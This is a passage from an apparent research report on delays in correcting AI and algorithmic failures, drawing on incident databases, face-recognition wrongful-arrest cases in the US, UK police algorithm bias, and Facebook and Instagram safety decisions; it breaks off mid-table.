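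Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to date an incident by the harmful event, and to use the date of a lawsuit or recall only if they can't establish when the harm occurred. If a company later corrects the system, an editor can attach an article about the correction to the incident or add a dated note. The note is optional free text, and the standard form has no field for the date of a correction. An entry may therefore not show whether a company corrected a failure or how long the correction took.

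An older labelling scheme, described on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, does include an ending date, but annotators applied the scheme to only about 100 incidents. The ending date also may not be the date of a correction. If the invented hospital switched off its model, the incident would end that day with the faulty software unchanged.

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also depends on public submissions and press coverage. It includes broader complaints, such as misleading marketing and lost jobs, and had 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, compared its fields with those of two other databases. At the time, AIAAIC gave only the year of each incident,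 and none of the three databases had a field for what anyone did in response. AIAAIC may have added fields since.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models to build the monitor from the news. Every day, software retrieves AI-related events from a service that processes more than 150,000 articles. Language models discard the irrelevant events, sort the rest into incidents and potential harms, and use three articles about each event to write its summary and labels. The software adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as separate events. A correction that took five months could therefore appear as a new incident or not at all.

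The OECD has also designed a standard 29-item form that governments and others could use to report incidents (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). The only date on the form is that of the first known occurrence, and it is optional. People who file a report can record actions taken in response, such as mitigation or remediation, but the form has no field for when they happened. It also puts the developer and the deployer in a single field, so a researcher could not always tell which organisation had which role.

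### Five official responses

In 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database began to tag reports that contained a response. The database's page *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* describes this as an official public response from an organisation allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. It typically explains what happened, why, and what the organisation has done or will do about it.

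In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that were in the database on 10 March 2025. Editors had tagged responses in 48 incidents, or 5%. About half of these had a single tagged report, while one had 28. The researchers read all 638 reports attached to the 48 incidents and judged that only five of the tagged reports were official responses that a developer or deployer had volunteered.

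The paper gives two totals for the tagged reports, 163 and 64. The correct total must be 163, because it fits both percentages the paper reports. It is 3.4% of 4,743, and five official responses out of 163 leave 97% that did not meet the definition. Five out of 64 would leave 92%.

The official responses included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. The maker of a security robot published an incident report after the robot hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre, and Google posted a statement after its Gemini chatbot generated images of racially diverse Nazis. In each case the company could hardly deny what had happened. Richards and colleagues found that the companies promised to learn and improve but did not say what they had learned or what they would do differently. A researcher could use these statements to find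 out when a company acknowledged a failure, but not when it corrected the failure.

### Do known owners respond less often?

Richards and colleagues conclude that a known responsible party does not make a response more likely, and they find some evidence that it makes one less likely. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Both the developer and the deployer were unknown in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a tagged response. This finding seems to contradict the idea that clear responsibility speeds up correction.

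Converting the percentages into approximate numbers of incidents shows where the difference comes from:

| Who developed and deployed the system | All incidents | Incidents with a tagged response | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same known organisation | 433 | 16 | 4% |
| Both unknown | 90 | 14 | 16% |
| All other cases | 439 | 18 | 4% |

Only the incidents with no known developer or deployer stand out. Among the rest, the same organisation developed and deployed the system in 50% of all incidents and in 47% of the 34 that had a response, a difference of about one incident. The data therefore show no sign that organisations in sole control respond more or less often than others.

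About 80% of the incidents with no known developer or deployer involve deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people. Often an anonymous person has used a tool that worked as intended, so there may be no malfunction for an owner to correct.

Since neither the developer nor the deployer was known, the tagged responses came from other people. In one case, AI-generated nude images of girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated among students. Parents wrote letters and organised meetings, the school promised to raise awareness, the police investigated, and legislators proposed new laws. One of the girls started a charity for victims. Editors tagged 21 responses to this incident, but none of the people who responded could change the software that produced the images. Together with the incident that had 28, it accounts for 30% of all tagged reports.

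Timing may also explain some of the difference. Editors started tagging responses in 2023, and convincing deepfakes are a fairly recent problem. Many older incidents, including car crashes and biased algorithms, entered the database before the tagging began.

Even a perfect count of official responses would be a poor measure of how many corrections were made, because a company can apologise without changing its system or correct the system without saying so publicly.

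### Replies that blame someone else

Many of the tagged reports included a statement that the company had given to a journalist or regulator, and these statements often blamed a third party or the user. When critics accused Sports Illustrated of publishing AI-generated articles under the names of invented authors, a spokesperson for its publisher said that the articles came from an outside supplier. The supplier had assured the publisher that people wrote and edited them. The publisher could remove the articles, but only the supplier knew how they had been produced.

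A sepsis model from Epic Systems, which supplies records software to hospitals, is much closer to the invented hospital example. Researchers at a hospital found that it made significantly more errors in use than Epic had advertised. A spokesperson replied that Epic's customers "had the ability to tailor the sepsis model to their specific practice".

Epic's reply may well have been true, but its relevance depends on what the hospitals could change. If they could adjust only the score at which the model raised an alert, they could mitigate its errors by trading missed cases against false alarms, but they could not make it better at telling septic patients from others. If they could retrain it on their own patients, they had some power to correct it, though they would also have needed the staff, the data and a reason to suspect that it was failing. In its reply, Epic did not specify which of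 these it meant, or whether it or the hospital should act first.

The reply is good evidence of a dispute over responsibility, but it doesn't show how long the dispute delayed a correction. To measure that delay, a researcher would need to know when Epic or a hospital first heard about the errors, when each began working on them, and when somebody tested the result. An entry based on news reports is unlikely to contain any of these dates.

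Some of the paper's smaller comparisons fit the idea of diffuse responsibility better than its main result. Richards and colleagues found no response from large technology companies to incidents in which another business had deployed their language model. They did find responses to similar incidents, such as Tay and Gemini, in which the company had both built and deployed the chatbot. They suggest that third-party deployment may have made it harder to hold the developers to account. This comparison is fairer than one between deepfakes and car crashes, but it rests on a handful of cases. The paper's appendix also includes an exception, a Microsoft blog post about Bing Chat, which it lists among incidents with a separate developer and deployer.

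Other examples suggest that companies respond according to the pressure on them. In seven of the incidents with responses, a single organisation had built and deployed the system and harmed its own users. Legislators held the organisation to account in three of these, in some cases using existing trading and data laws. The responses to the other four were mostly slight, ranging from a statement to the temporary removal of a feature. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay offended users, but when one of its systems harmed another organisation, it opened an official investigation within a month.

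Microsoft controlled the system in both cases, so unclear ownership can't explain the difference. A harmed organisation may be able to make inaction worse for a company, which would shorten the delay in the waiting game, but two incidents years apart are not strong evidence for this. Public bodies seem to have faced even less pressure. The researchers found only one response among the incidents in which a government agency deployed a system from a known developer, and it concerned new rules for face recognition at the Detroit police.

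### The dates a study would need

Recent research has used these databases for purposes other than measuring the time from a failure report to a correction. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) sorted 874 incidents by type of failure, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) developed a way to match new reports with existing incidents. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracked how press attention shifted among 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks.

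The gap between the first article about the harm and the first about a correction, among those attached to an incident, is an unreliable estimate of that time because the company may have known about the problem long before the press did. The articles also tend to stop too early. One of the database's most active contributors told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for reports on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time.

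This creates a severe form of censoring. If contributors usually lost interest after two months, they might record Waymo's first software change for school buses, which took 56 days, but miss Twitter's change to its image cropping, which took 228 days. A researcher also could not treat the Twitter failure as still open at two months, because nobody would have checked. Methods for unfinished cases require the last date on which a failure was known to be uncorrected.

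The table lists what a study of ownership and delay would need, with the nearest information now available:

| Purpose | Nearest existing information | What a study would need |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the clock | Date of the incident | Date on which a responsible organisation received the first failure report |
| Timing the mitigation | Ending date, for about 100 incidents | Date and type of the step that reduced the harm, and who took it |
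| Timing the correction | Optional editor's note | Date of the change, and evidence that it worked |
| Identifying the owner | Names of the developer and deployer | Who had the duty and the power to correct the failure, and whether anyone disputed this |
| Counting reassignments | None | Date of each transfer between teams or organisations |
| Handling open cases | None | Last date on which someone confirmed that the failure remained |
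| Adjusting for difficulty | Severity of the harm, in some schemes | A rating by someone who did not know how long the correction took |

The AI Incident Database could fill some of these gaps fairly easily. In the October 2026 edition of their guide, Atherton and McGregor define a response as any concrete action that someone takes because of an incident, including action by courts, regulators or victims. They list containment and correction as separate types, which roughly correspond to mitigation and correction as defined here. If editors recorded the type, date and actor for each response, researchers could at least separate an owner's correction from a parents' meeting. Without those details, the broader definition will make the number of responses even harder to interpret, and counts from before and after the change will not be comparable.

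Better database fields would not help with failures that never reach the news. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that harms inside private organisations are probably underrepresented. They also advise editors to treat a statistical disparity as an "issue" rather than an incident until someone can identify the underlying events. The hypothetical hospital's low catch rate for rural patients could be classed as an issue under this rule.

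*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers and deployers can collect much fuller information about their own systems. The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose AI poses systemic risks to report serious incidents to the authorities. A 2025 draft of the law's accompanying code of practice also asked them for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. A complete chain of events would include many of the missing dates, but researchers could use them only if the authorities shared them.

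## Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

Court filings often contain the dates that incident databases leave out. When police arrest the wrong person after a face-recognition search, a later lawsuit can show who ran the search, who received the result and when the case was dropped. But the filings mostly give the plaintiff's side, and courts have not tested many of their claims.

For each case, it is worth measuring how long the authorities took to clear the person and how long the police took to change how they use the software. Other people remain exposed to the same mistake until the police make that change.

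### From a list of lookalikes to an arrest

An operator starts a search by submitting a still picture of the suspect, called the probe image. Software reduces the face to a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for every face in a database, and ranks the closest candidates by score. A score of 93% measures how similar the two sets of numbers are. It does not mean there is a 93% chance that both pictures show the same person.

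Large databases contain many lookalikes. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida runs one that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (Lipton, Rao and colleagues, 2026) in a lawsuit by Robert Dillon, a Florida man. If each stranger's picture had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the cut-off, a search of that database would still return about 38 pictures of strangers. If the culprit isn't in the database, every picture returned shows the wrong person.

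A photo lineup can then make a false match look confirmed. The detective places the candidate's picture among several "fillers", pictures of people who resemble the candidate. The software chose the candidate for looking like the culprit, so an innocent candidate will often be the face closest to the one the witness remembers. If the witness picks that face, the identification comes from the same search as the match, even though it looks like independent evidence. Dillon's lawyers count 15 publicly known wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches in the United States. In more than half, a witness had picked the wrong person from a set of photos.

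Vendors, database holders and many police departments say that a match is only an investigative lead, which detectives must confirm by other means. The vendor Clearview AI attaches this warning to its results, according to *State v. Tolbert*, a case summary by NACDL, an association of defence lawyers. The rule is sensible, but it leaves the checking to the next person who handles the match.

Dillon's case shows how far that can go. Police in Jacksonville Beach suspected him of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home. The statements below come from his complaint and from ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026):

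| Agency | Part in the case | What its officials said |
|---|---|---|
| Pinellas County Sheriff's Office | Runs the image database | Liability "rests solely with any officer" who treats a result as grounds for arrest |
| Jacksonville Sheriff's Office | Ran the search and allegedly reported "a 93% match" without any warning | The sheriff would probably throw out an officer who offered only a match as grounds for arrest |
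| Jacksonville Beach police | Investigated and requested the arrest warrant | Whether to issue a warrant is "solely their decision", meaning the prosecutors' |
| Lee County Sheriff's Office | Made the arrest | "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville" |

The prosecutors received the warrant request on 31 July 2024, and a judge signed the warrant the next day. Both had to rely largely on the investigating officer's written account, which Dillon alleges left out his denial, his address and other evidence in his favour. The database holder also relied on the officer to check the match, while the officer's department pointed to the prosecutors.

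### Robert Dillon's 314 days

These dates are from the *First Amended Complaint*:

| Date | Event | Days since the match |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2023 | The investigating officer receives the match and phones Dillon, who denies any involvement | 0 |
| 10 January 2024 | A restaurant manager picks Dillon from six photos | 26 |
| 12 January 2024 | A search of licence-plate cameras finds neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the crime | 28 |
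| 19 January to 31 July 2024 | Nobody adds anything to the file | 35 to 229 |
| 26 August 2024 | A deputy arrests Dillon at home | 255 |
| 24 October 2024 | Prosecutors drop the charges | 314 |

The complaint says 69 days passed between the arrest and the dropped charges, but the dates it gives are 59 days apart. The time from the failure report to Dillon's clearance matters more here. By the definitions in earlier sections, Dillon made that report himself on the day of the match, when he told the officer by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The authorities then took 314 days to clear him, including 255 days before the arrest.

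Dillon also called the department's own number. The person who answered knew of no such investigation and said the officer's call sounded like a scam. His local police also thought the call was a hoax. Neither conversation led anyone to reconsider the match.

Within four weeks, the officer allegedly had the evidence needed to doubt the match. The manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, and Dillon, who lived 300 miles away, was unlikely to be one. The file then stayed with the same officer for more than six months with no new entries. This makes a lack of incentive or overwork a more likely explanation for the delay than misrouting.

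Dropping the charges did not undo all the damage. Dillon says it took nearly a year to expunge the arrest from his record, and that the county removed his mugshot from its website only after a television reporter intervened.

He also alleges that neither Jacksonville Beach nor the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office changed its practice. If so, the practice had gone uncorrected for more than 20 months when he filed the amended complaint in July 2026. In March 2026, police arrested Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, for a car theft in Jacksonville. The sheriff's office had allegedly described a search result as an "85% match" and then done nothing more than show the victim a photo lineup. Richardson spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. The same agency ran the search and investigated the crime, so a handover between agencies can't explain the error.

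When Dillon first sued in June 2026, the defendants included the Pinellas sheriff, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The amended complaint no longer names the sheriff. The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, represents Dillon and also represented Robert Williams in Detroit.

### Three arrests in Detroit

Detroit bought face-recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. Three people later sued over wrongful arrests:

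| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Police arrest Michael Oliver, who spends three days in custody |
| 19 September 2019 | The city's lead-only rule takes effect |
| January 2020 | Police arrest Robert Williams, who spends about 30 hours in custody |
| June 2020 | National media report Williams's arrest |
| 13 April 2021 | Williams sues |
| February 2023 | Police arrest Porcha Woodruff, who is eight months pregnant and spends 10 hours in custody |
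| August 2023 | The media report Woodruff's lawsuit, and the police chief announces new rules |
| 30 May 2024 | The city's police board approves revised rules |
| 28 June 2024 | A federal court enters Williams's settlement |

Clearing people took far less time than changing the practice. The charges against Oliver lasted only weeks, but the settlement came four years and five months after Williams's arrest, and police arrested Woodruff in the meantime.

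The rule that a match is only a lead was already in force when Detroit police arrested Williams. The ACLU of Maryland quotes a Detroit directive, in force from September 2019, under which a match was not a positive identification and needed further investigation. The search that produced Williams's name came before any such policy, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, but the arrest came about four months after the directive took effect. The department, however, said in a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that general policies guided officers at the time and that it wrote a specific policy "following the incident".

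The 2019 policy also prohibited officers from using a match as the sole basis for an arrest. A lineup could supply the second basis, so a department could follow the rule as written and still rely on a single faulty search. In Williams's case, detectives asked a store employee who had not been present at the theft to pick the thief from six photos. In Woodruff's case, the carjacking victim picked her photo.

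The police chief at the time of Williams's arrest blamed the detective. He told the police board that it was "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work", according to Williams's *First Amended Complaint* (2024). This resembles a moral crumple zone, but unlike the operators in Elish's cases, the detective could have checked the match. Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit during the theft, and he alleges that even a basic inquiry would have shown this. Criticising the detective may have been fair, but it did not close the lineup loophole.

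Detroit moved faster after Woodruff's case. The police chief announced new policies in the month her lawsuit became public, while Williams's suit was still in progress, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Her case, the third known, may have added pressure that the first two had not, or the city may already have been preparing to settle.

### What Detroit's settlement assigned

The settlement, attached to the U.S. District Court's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), kept the 2019 warning almost word for word. The main change was to say who must do what:

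| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Officer requesting a search | Confirm that he or she has completed the training |
| Examiner | Reject unsuitable images and list anything that could make the result less reliable |
| Second examiner and a supervisor | Sign off on each lead |
| Investigator | Find reliable evidence beyond the lead and any lineup |
| Supervisor | Check that independent evidence exists before a photo lineup |
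| Two commanding officers | Approve in writing any arrest or warrant request that follows a lead |
| Civil Rights Division | Audit past cases and tell prosecutors about arrests without independent evidence |
| Board of Police Commissioners | Receive weekly and annual reports and approve rule changes |
| Federal court | Enforce the agreement for four years |

The rules also make one official, the Local Agency Security Officer, primarily responsible for the programme and for enforcing the policy. Only a witness who saw the suspect in person may view a lineup, and an officer who doesn't know which photo shows the suspect must conduct it. Any warrant request must include the examiner's report with its warnings, so prosecutors and judges should no longer have to rely on the detective's description of the match.

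Many people now have to approve an arrest, which could lead each of them to rely on the others, but their tasks differ and any of them can stop the process. The settlement also increased the penalty for violations, which now count as major misconduct, with dismissal from the department as the stated remedy. Because clearer duties and harsher penalties were introduced together, Detroit's results can't show which mattered more.

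Those results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. BridgeDetroit reports 115 search requests in 2020, 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. The 2025 figure was 91% lower than the 2023 figure, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. In 2020, 60% of requests produced a possible match, whereas only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. The department attributes the decline to the new rules. Its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) records no searches that violated policy between 1 January and 28 December 2025.

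Detroit's 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 are too few to show whether its new checks would catch a false match. If the city ran about 100 searches a year from 2017 to early 2023, the three known wrongful arrests amount to one for every 200 searches. At that rate, 37 searches would have had only about a one-in-six chance of causing another, even under the old rules. Running fewer searches still counts as mitigation, because it has clearly reduced the opportunity for harm.

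The audit might have supplied better evidence. It covered arrests and warrants from February 2017 to 10 August 2023, and the settlement gave the department 180 days to carry it out. A police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the audit was complete but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings. Without the findings, outsiders can't tell how many other arrests rested on a match and a lineup alone. When BridgeDetroit asked the state police, who now run searches for Detroit, how many requests the city had made since 2020, they quoted $1,000 to produce the records.

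### Departments with weaker rules, or none

In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Detectives in Fargo had identified her with face recognition. She spent about six months in jail and lost her home, her car and her dog, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

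She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, which had no power to withdraw North Dakota's charges. She was released on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Those records already existed when the marshals arrested her, so the delay was not due to any technical difficulty in establishing the truth.

In September 2026 Lipps sued Fargo and the detective for $10 million. She alleges that the department had no policy, training or oversight for face recognition. She also alleges that the search used the photo on the suspect's fake identity card instead of the surveillance footage, and that the detective did not disclose this. According to the lawsuit, police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same result and considered it insufficient on its own to support charges.

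Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of check fraud in 2024 after a face-recognition match, although his complaint says department policy already treated matches as leads only (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), a newsletter post, adds that the search also returned another man's Facebook profile and that the lawsuit does not explain why the detective chose Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing.

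The two intervals for each person look like this:

| Person and place | Time until cleared | Time until the practice changed |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver, Detroit | Three days in custody, charges dropped within weeks | 4 years 11 months |
| Williams, Detroit | About 30 hours in custody | 4 years 5 months |
| Woodruff, Detroit | 10 hours in custody | 1 year 4 months |
| Dillon, Jacksonville Beach | 59 days from arrest to dropped charges | Allegedly unchanged after 20 months |
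| Lipps, Fargo | From July to 24 December 2025 in custody | Not established |
| Osorio, Florence | Arrested in 2024, charges dropped in 2025 | Not established |

For Detroit, the last column covers the period from the arrest to the settlement. Release from custody is also an imperfect measure of being cleared, because charges can continue afterward.

Jacksonville Beach also had a lead-only rule. Its 2022 order required the department to make its "own identity determination", but Dillon alleges that the order never explained what that required. An officer could think a lineup was enough. A rule that only tells officers to investigate further seems to protect people less than one that specifies what evidence they need and who must check it. The comparison is weak, though, because it covers only departments with known mistakes. Others may have had equally vague rules and arrested nobody wrongly,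 or made errors that never became public.

### The UK police database

British police search about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The Home Office, the interior ministry, bought the search algorithm from the company Cognitec, and forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Trained users and investigating officers must review each possible match and look for other evidence.

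The Home Office and police chiefs commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, a measurement institute, to test the algorithm independently. If the right person was in the database, the algorithm returned a match more than 99% of the time. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, searches for people who were not in the database returned false matches 5.5% of the time for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people.

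Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used internal documents to establish what the police chiefs knew and did:

| Date | Who learned of the problem | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The Home Office, whose own tests found more false positives for women than men and differences between racial groups | No change reported |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs, from the independent test | Their national council raised the score needed for a match |
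| October 2024 | The council heard complaints from forces about fewer leads | It reversed the increase |
| Late November 2025 | The data-protection regulator | It asked the Home Office for urgent clarification |
| 4 December 2025 | The public | The Home Office published the test and said it had bought a replacement |

The higher threshold reduced the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. According to the council's documents, it also greatly reduced the bias. Some of the lost matches were probably useful leads, so the forces had a reason to object. But they kept using the old setting for more than a year. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be more than 300,000 searches after the chiefs learned of the problem.

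The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had not known about the bias in the facial recognition technology, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). British police faced no publicity over the bias until December 2025, whereas the companies in the Gender Shades audit faced publicity within weeks.

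The Home Office argued that manual review had always reduced the risk of investigating the wrong person. This argument uses the lead-only rule to justify keeping a faulty algorithm in service, because harm would also require a human mistake. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false match. Forces that don't look for such errors also won't report them.

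The Home Office planned to test the new algorithm early in 2026 and expected it to be in use that year. It said the algorithm could run at settings with no significant difference between demographic groups. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine the use of face recognition.

### Why correction took so long

Unclear ownership best explains the lack of change in Florida. After Dillon's arrest, each agency could point to a mistake by another. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office allegedly had no procedure for finding out what other departments did with its results, so it could send out a false match and never learn that the match was wrong. But Detroit's police took years to close the lineup loophole even though they controlled the searches, the investigations and their own rules. In Britain, the police chiefs' council raised the threshold as soon as it learned about the bias, so it evidently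 had the power to act.

Legal protection for officers may also have reduced the pressure. In the United States, qualified immunity shields officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to grant that protection to the detective in Osorio's case at this stage of the lawsuit, and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but does not decide whether the detective did anything wrong.

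Woodruff lost her case in August 2025, when Levy (2025) ruled for the Detroit detective in *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*. Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the detective lacked probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, according to Michigan Public (2025), so immunity is not needed to explain the ruling. The judge called the arrest troubling but noted that the detective was not immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out. Her lawyer planned to appeal. A standard that depends on what an officer knew gives the officer little reason to find out more. Owens and colleagues describe similar strategic ignorance in hospitals.

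A city can still change its rules where immunity applies. Detroit rewrote its policy without a judgment against the city, and the settlement states that it is not an admission of liability.

Secrecy makes other departments wait longer to learn from a mistake. The *First Amended Complaint* gives the month of arrest and the month of the first public report for 13 cases other than Dillon's. The median gap is eight months, and the longest is 58 months, for Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident arrested at the request of Maryland police in June 2021. This calculation omits cases that are still secret, so the true delays are probably longer.

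Police can also hide a face-recognition search from the court. In February 2024, Cleveland police sent a video image to a state intelligence group, which ran it through Clearview AI, according to the ACLU of Ohio. Advocates allege that a detective then obtained a search warrant without telling the judge that the identification came from face recognition. A judge who doesn't know about the face-recognition search can't ask whether anyone confirmed the result. But secrecy explains little of the delay in Detroit, where Williams's arrest was national news four years before the settlement.

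The explanation that police face few consequences for errors fits more of the evidence. Jacksonville Beach promoted Dillon's investigating officer 40 days after prosecutors dropped the charges. Detroit paid Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) and Oliver $110,000 (Kamani, 2026, *Oliver v. City of Detroit*). Together, those payments equal about 17% of the $2.37 million the city had spent on the technology. The city made both payments from its own funds, years after the arrests.

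The British reversal is the clearest example because the same council made both decisions, about a month apart, with the same algorithm. Responsibility for the threshold had not become less clear in between. Police forces noticed they were getting fewer leads and complained. Most of the people the software wrongly suggested as matches would never have known about the search, so they could not complain in the same way.

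## Recommender harms and chatbot faults at companies that own the whole system

The British police chiefs could change the threshold on their face-recognition searches, but an outside company had written the algorithm. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic build the systems they run, so they can change them without a vendor's agreement. If unclear ownership were the main cause of delay, these companies should correct failures quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic did deal with several chatbot faults within days or weeks, but some harms on Meta's Facebook and Instagram lasted for years after staff first reported them.

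### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender chooses which posts, videos or accounts to show each user. For every candidate post, it predicts the chance that the user will like it, comment on it or share it. It multiplies each chance by a number of points, adds up the results and puts the post with the highest total first:

score = sum of (points for an action × predicted chance of that action)

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report from internal documents that Facebook's point system in 2018 gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it. The photo scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. An insulting political post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment scores 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.25, even if the comment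 would be a complaint.

Facebook also lowers the scores of posts it suspects are harmful. In this invented example, halving the political post's score would still leave it just ahead of the photo.

Several teams share the work on a recommender system. Engineers adjust the ranking formula, product teams design the features around it, and a safety team (called the integrity team at Facebook) looks for harmful side effects. A growth team estimates how a proposed change would affect the number of users. The safety team can propose a new formula, but senior managers have to approve it. So although the company as a whole has both the duty to reduce the harm and the power to correct its cause, the safety team has only the duty.

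### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

By late 2017, people were commenting, liking and resharing less on Facebook, according to internal charts that Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes. The company decided to rank posts by how many "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) they would produce. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said publicly that the change would improve users' well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz give these dates:

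| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | Zuckerberg announces the change |
| Summer 2018 | In repeated surveys, many users say that their feeds have got worse |
| Autumn 2018 | The head of the publisher BuzzFeed complains that its most divisive posts spread furthest |
| April 2019 | Researchers report similar complaints from European political parties, and a data scientist proposes limiting posts that reach strangers through chains of reshares |
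| Spring 2020 | Facebook reduces the boost for posts likely to be reshared, but only on civic and health topics |
| April 2020 | Zuckerberg declines to extend this widely if it would reduce engagement |
| August 2021 | Facebook says it is expanding tests that give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts |

Facebook made its first partial change nearly two years after the surveys and announced wider tests about three years after them. Even then, it had not made a correction, because it had not shown that the tests worked.

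Zuckerberg could approve the change, but it would have lowered MSI, the measure that Facebook's own data scientists blamed for the harm. A memo about the April 2020 meeting recorded his condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This made a broad correction almost impossible, since giving less weight to comments and shares usually produces fewer of them.

It was clear who was responsible at the top. MPR News' *People or profit?* (2021), an Associated Press story about the leaked documents, puts final responsibility on Zuckerberg and quotes a former employee who called his power over the company dictatorial. The owner's lack of incentive to fix the problem explains the delay, while models of shared responsibility don't.

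Facebook disputed much of this. A spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the site existed. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw content ranking, said that people would find ways to exploit any algorithm, and that Facebook made the 2021 change because it judged engagement a poor guide for sensitive topics such as politics. Monika Bickert, the head of global policy management, told the Associated Press in an interview carried by Fortune (2021), "We do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety." BuzzFeed also had its own reason to complain, because its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. The 2018 change had benefits too, since users found posts from close contacts more meaningful and those posts were more trustworthy. But Facebook's data scientists blamed the formula's emphasis on comments and reshares, and the company could have kept the rest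 of the formula.

### Five months to find a ranking fault

Facebook's next ranking problem was a malfunction. In October 2021, engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The software that should have demoted posts from repeat offenders was spreading them instead, and their views rose by as much as 30%. The system also failed at times to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. Engineers fixed the fault on 11 March 2022, between 131 and 161 days after noticing the surge, according to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022).

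The repair was delayed because engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks and then returned several times, which makes a fault hard to study. The faulty code dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect for two years, so a search through recent changes might have missed it. Facebook classed the problem as a level-one event, one step below its most serious category. There is no sign that anyone opposed the repair or expected it to damage an important measure.

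The internal report described a "massive ranking failure" that exposed up to half of News Feed views to possible harm. According to TechHQ, Meta replied that it had detected five episodes with small, temporary effects on its metrics, and that The Verge had "vastly overstated" the fault. Both accounts could be accurate, because a fault can put half of all views at risk while changing few of them.

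### Private accounts for teenagers

Instagram's delay in making teenagers' accounts private is harder to attribute to engineering. Strangers could find teenagers through search or recommendations and then message them. The fullest account is Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for school districts suing Meta and other companies. It quotes Meta's documents and staff testimony, but the plaintiffs' lawyers chose the quotations.

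| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | Guy Rosen, a senior executive, emails Adam Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, about strangers messaging girls |
| Autumn 2019 | A researcher recommends making all teenagers' accounts private by default |
| April 2020 | Leaders decide against new default settings |
| August 2020 | Five teams recommend a launch, the growth team objects, and Meta does not launch |
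| March 2021 | Meta announces limits on messages from adults to teenagers who don't follow them |
| 2021 | New users under 16 see a choice of account with "private" already selected |
| February 2022 | Staff find that half of message requests to teenagers still come from adults |
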